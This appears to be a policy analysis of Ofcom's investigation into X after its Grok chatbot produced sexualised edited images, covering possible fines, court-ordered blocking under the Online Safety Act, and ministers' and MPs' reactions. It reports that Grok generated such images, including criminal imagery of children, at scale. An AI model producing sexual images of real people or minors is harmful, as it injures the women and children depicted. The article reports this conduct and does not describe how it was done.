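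Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave its fullest defence on 20 October, before the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. He acknowledged a perception that Ofcom was slow and legalistic, and blamed it mostly on poor communication, though he said performance mattered too. He said Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes of practice, which looks like inactivity from outside but has to come before enforcement. He would not take "stupid risk profiles on key legal cases". He gave Grok as an example of the difficulty, saying Ofcom did not know what the chatbot had done until the investigation, because "it just appeared".

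Ofcom faces a real risk of legal challenge. Cheshire told the MPs that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week as one of two people facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. If a court overturned a decision against X because Ofcom had skipped a step, the women and children in the pictures would have waited for nothing. Ofcom's win ten days later is some evidence that its caution works.

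The rest of the defence is less convincing in X's case. Ofcom already had codes on illegal content when it opened the investigation, so writing them can't explain much of the delay. The problem wasn't new either, since 404 Media had reported it in May 2025. Cheshire may have meant that Ofcom didn't know how the system worked internally, which is fair, but Ofcom could have asked for that information.

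Cheshire also named X as an early example of a company that had changed its behaviour, and argued that outcomes for the public matter more than the number of fines or days in court. Ofcom can take credit for the age-gate repair. Its contribution to the January restrictions is less clear, because several governments were putting pressure on X at the same time.

Ofcom can move faster in some cases. By the day it opened the X investigation, it had issued six fines under duties less than a year old, including one against an AI nudification site that lacked robust age checks. The comparison is limited, because whether a site has an age check is a far simpler question than whether a huge platform took proportionate steps against a new kind of abuse. But the need for a decision that survives in court explains a slow final decision better than it explains the lack of a provisional one, which X could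 respond to before anything became binding.

Some of the delay comes from the Act. In a letter to the Lords committee on 6 October, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), Ofcom's head of online safety suggested that Parliament consider a new power for urgent cases. Ofcom could then require a service to take interim action where there was a risk of serious harm, subject to limits and safeguards. With that power, Ofcom might have told X to switch off image editing in the first week of January, before deciding whether X had broken the law.

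## Fines, blocking and the government's talk of restricting X

If Ofcom decides that X broke its duties, it can fine X and require it to take specific steps to comply or to remedy the harm. Only a court can order X to be blocked, and the legal tests for that are much stricter than the political argument in January suggested.

### How large a fine could be

Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of the provider's "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. The percentage sets the limit for any provider with qualifying revenue above £180 million. The revenue figure comes from the most recent complete accounting period, so a decision in 2027 would probably draw on accounts for 2026.

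Whose revenue counts depends on whom Ofcom holds liable. If Ofcom fines only the company that provides X, the revenue that counts is what that company earns worldwide from the relevant parts of its regulated services, according to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025). If revenue comes only partly from those parts, the company must divide it in a "just and reasonable" way. Revenue from advertising shown among users' posts would presumably count, but revenue from SpaceX's rocket launches would not.

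The maximum fine changes if Ofcom holds two or more companies in the group jointly liable. Lord Leong, speaking for the government in September 2025, told peers that the limit then depends on the whole group's worldwide revenue, "whether or not that revenue is referable to a regulated service" (Hansard, 2025). The group includes every company tied to X's provider by common ownership when Ofcom issues its decision. Ofcom could therefore count SpaceX's revenue without pursuing SpaceX, by holding X's provider and xAI jointly liable. SpaceX took over xAI a month after Ofcom opened the case, which greatly raised the possible maximum.

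Schedule 15 of the Act lets Ofcom hold a parent company jointly liable without showing that the parent contributed to the failure, although a parent that merely holds most of the votes can avoid this by satisfying Ofcom that it has no other form of control. Ofcom can hold a sister company jointly liable only if that company's acts or omissions contributed to the failure. xAI owned X before the SpaceX deal and may still count as a parent. If it is now a sister company, Ofcom would have to show that it contributed, which shouldn't be hard because xAI built Grok. The Act also allows joint liability for an individual who controls the provider, so in principle Musk could be liable too. Ofcom has given no sign that it is considering any of these options.

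If Ofcom held X's provider and SpaceX jointly liable and used SpaceX's accounts for 2025, the maximum fine would be about $1.87 billion, a tenth of the $18.67 billion in group revenue that Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports for that year. SpaceX's net loss of $4.9 billion would not lower the maximum, which is based on revenue, not profit. The revenue figure appears to include X, which Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* lists with Grok in the company's AI business.

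The maximum fine would be higher if it were based on the 2026 accounts. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter alone (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), about 40% of what the whole group earned in 2025. Some of that revenue came from leasing out computers and had nothing to do with altered photographs, but it would still count under joint liability.

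X's own qualifying revenue, which would set the maximum fine if Ofcom fined only X's provider, is not public. Ofcom probably knows the figure. Griffiths told peers that Ofcom now has these figures for the big companies because it needed them to calculate the fees companies pay towards the cost of regulation.

These are all upper limits. Ofcom must set a fine that is proportionate to the failure, taking into account the failure's effects and anything the company has done to put it right. X's restrictions on Grok would presumably count in its favour. If Ofcom proposes a fine for X's provider in a provisional notice, the final fine on that company alone cannot be larger. Outsiders could therefore judge X's real exposure much better from a provisional notice than from the 10% rule.

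### What Ofcom has fined companies so far

Ofcom has never imposed a fine close to these sums. On 4 September, for example, it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding information request (Ofcom, 2026).

| Fines under the Act | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| AVS Group, a pornography company, by 12 January 2026 | £1 million |
| Pornography provider, 4 September 2026 | £730,000 |
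| All 31 fines, on 11 providers, up to 6 October 2026 | Over £7 million |
| Amount paid by then, by two providers | £135,000 |

Companies had paid less than 2% of what they owed. The 31 fines averaged about £230,000 and together came to less than half of the £18 million that Ofcom could fine even a small company for a single breach.

This record is a poor guide to what would happen with X. Ofcom has mostly fined small services based overseas, and Griffiths says some of them set themselves up to avoid enforcement. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs, but it may need a foreign court to recognise the judgment if the assets are abroad. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and to have assets Ofcom can pursue if they don't.

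Ofcom published a reminder in July that it cannot get a website blocked just because its owner hasn't paid a fine, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. An unpaid fine can support an application to block a service only if the company is also still breaking its duties.

### How a court could cut X off

The Act calls the court orders "business disruption measures". They bind other companies that X relies on, such as payment firms and internet providers.

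Ofcom starts the process by applying to a court, in England and Wales the High Court or the county court. For a full order under section 144, it must show that X has failed to meet a duty and that the failure is continuing. It must also show one of the following:

- X has not taken the steps that Ofcom ordered in a final decision.
- X has not paid a fine, in a case where Ofcom ordered no such steps.
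- X would be likely to disobey if Ofcom did order steps.
- The circumstances or the risk of harm justify going to court early.

Ofcom can use the last two before issuing even a provisional notice, so the early stage of the X case does not rule out an application.

The court then decides for itself whether Ofcom has proved its case. It can make the order only if it finds that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. It must also consider the rights of X, X's users in the UK, and the companies that would have to act.

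If the court agrees, it can make payment firms stop transferring money for X, advertising networks stop supplying it with adverts and search engines stop showing it in results. The order can force these companies to end their contracts, but its effects must stay within the UK as far as possible. Losing payments could matter to X, which charges for access to Grok's image tools. The effect on advertising is harder to predict because Ofcom referred to "advertisers" withdrawing in its January summary, but the Act's example is advertising technology. It's less clear that an order could stop a brand from buying space directly from X.

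Blocking requires a separate order under section 146. Ofcom has to meet the same conditions and also show that cutting off payments and other support has failed to prevent significant harm, or would probably fail. The court can then order internet providers to impede access to X and app stores to withdraw its app. The order can cover just part of a service, which in theory would allow a block on Grok's images alone, but internet providers may be unable in practice to separate them from the rest of X.

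Section 145 covers interim orders on payment firms and other supporting services, and section 147 covers interim orders restricting access to X. For either, the court must find that X is *likely* to be failing in its duties, that the potential harm is too serious to wait for proof, and that there are "prima facie grounds" (enough evidence at first sight) to think a full order would succeed. For an interim block, Ofcom must also show that lesser measures would not be enough. An interim order lasts until it expires or the court decides on a full one.

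### Why X's changes make a block harder

Ofcom can still fine X for what it did wrong in December, but a full order requires a continuing failure, and X weakened the case for an order when it restricted the Grok account in January. At the height of the surge, Ofcom could have pointed to thousands of new sexualised images an hour. To get an order now, it would need evidence that X's systems are still inadequate and that the remaining harm is serious enough to justify cutting off the platform.

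Even once the images are gone, Ofcom could argue that X is still in breach if it never assessed the risks of the "Edit image" button. But the court would have to weigh the order against the present risk, and a missing risk assessment would be a weak reason to block a platform with millions of British users. Interim orders have the same problem, because they too depend on what X is doing now.

Ofcom has been cautious about blocking throughout. Its officials told an audience in Edinburgh on 27 January that they would not shy away from asking a court to block X, but would have to clear a high bar (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*). A week later Ofcom said it was unlikely to seek such orders "routinely", given the possible effect on freedom of expression. It has been readier to use the power elsewhere, and in January warned the provider of a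 suicide forum that it was prepared to go to court quickly if any breach continued.

In October Griffiths suggested several ways for Parliament to make the orders easier to get. One was to remove the need for a continuing breach, so that Ofcom could act against a service that had stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again. Griffiths was thinking of sites that block British users but could let them back in. The same reasoning could apply to X, which could loosen Grok's filters as quickly as it tightened them.

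Another proposal, to lower the evidence needed for an interim order, would have made more difference in January. Griffiths says an interim order currently takes about as much evidence as a full one, which defeats much of its purpose. Ofcom would instead need only grounds to suspect a breach, urgency, and a risk of serious harm to the public interest. It could arguably have met that test on the day it opened the investigation. Griffiths also suggested letting Ofcom seek an order over an unpaid fine alone, and making clear that one order can extend to copies of a blocked site. These were ideas for a parliamentary committee to consider, and none of them is law.

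### What ministers said, and what they could do

On 9 January Prime Minister Keir Starmer raised the possibility of a ban, calling the images "disgraceful" and saying he had asked for "all options to be on the table". On 12 January he told Labour MPs that if X could not control Grok, the government would. The same day Kendall promised that the government would back Ofcom in using its full powers, and reminded X that these included asking a court to block access to the site in the UK. When an MP pressed her, she said that "absolutely no options are off the table", according to Westminster Brief.

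Neither of them could block X. Under the Act, a court makes the blocking order, and ministers' only formal role is to hear from Ofcom afterwards.

| Step | Who can take it |
| --- | --- |
| Press Ofcom to act | Ministers |
| Propose new laws | Ministers, with Parliament deciding |
| Stop using X for government communications | Ministers |
| Fine X or order it to change its systems | Ofcom |
| Cut off X's payments or advertising, or block it | A court, if Ofcom applies |

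Ministers pressed Ofcom and brought forward new offences and a power to regulate chatbots, but they stayed on X, although MPs from several parties, including Labour, wanted them to leave. Kendall said the government would keep its presence there under review. She argued that the government needed to be heard on X because 19 million people in the UK were on it and more than a quarter of them used it as their main source of news. Her argument was reasonable, but it was in tension with her support for a power that could block those users' access to X.

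Ministers later softened their position on restricting X. By April they were leaving enforcement to Ofcom, and the law they promised in September was not about restricting X.

### Censorship, sanctions and the Commons debate

Musk alleged censorship and also asked "Why is the UK government so fascist?", City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* reported. Starmer's spokesperson replied the government was "fully committed to the right to free speech", and Kendall told MPs that the issue was violence against women and girls. Ofcom said it was "not a censor" and that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

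These replies work well for the investigation, which concerns illegal images and how X handles them, but less well for a block, which would also cut people off from all the lawful content on X.

The American reaction was mostly about a possible block on X. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style" ban to protect women from "bikini images". Rogers was partly right, since some of the pictures of adults in swimwear may have been legal, but her description leaves out the worst material. Kendall cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, which had reported "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11.

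Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the US House of Representatives, called for sanctions against the UK if it banned X. In the Commons, the Conservative spokesperson asked whether ministers had spoken to Washington and what retaliation they expected, and noted that a technology deal between the two countries was already on hold. Kendall replied that President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, an American law against non-consensual intimate images. This was a good answer to the suggestion that only Britain objected to such images, but she did not answer the question about retaliation.

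The Conservatives supported enforcement by Ofcom and the ban on nudification tools, but objected to blocking a whole platform. They called that step "extraordinarily serious" and said no government had proposed it for TikTok, Google or Facebook when people misused those services. They also argued that some of the images were in a legal grey area. Kendall answered that the Conservatives had voted for the blocking power when they were in government. They had, but a party can support a power of last resort and still oppose using it against X.

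The Liberal Democrats wanted Ofcom to restrict access to X immediately and the National Crime Agency to open a criminal investigation into it. Their spokesperson said other countries had already banned X, but Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked only Grok, and both restored access within about three weeks. Kendall said she wanted speed too, but Ofcom could not have restricted access without a court order. Ellie Chowns, for the Greens, asked for the fullest possible fines and hard deadlines for both Ofcom and X, but Kendall set no deadline.

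Sarah Pochin of Reform UK called the Act ineffective against international platforms and asked how the government would get the images removed immediately. Kendall replied "by backing the law, not calling for it to be scrapped", referring to Reform's policy of repealing the Act. This was a fair political reply, but she did not explain how the images would be removed.

Another MP doubted that fines would bother Musk and wanted X blocked straight away. In its filing for the stock market listing, SpaceX warned investors that inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could lead to "loss of access to certain markets", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Companies list many risks that they don't expect to happen, and it was unclear whether this one applied to all of SpaceX or only to xAI.

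Civil liberties campaigners objected to the blocking powers while the Act was still a bill. Open Rights Group's *Access denied* criticised the orders at the time for targeting the companies that support a service rather than the service itself. An order can therefore require a payment firm or internet provider that has done nothing wrong to act against X. The Act partly addresses this concern by requiring the court to consider the rights of those companies and of X's users.

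One MP asked how a ban would work if people got round it with virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user in Britain appear to be in another country. Kendall said she believed a ban could be enforced but did not explain how.
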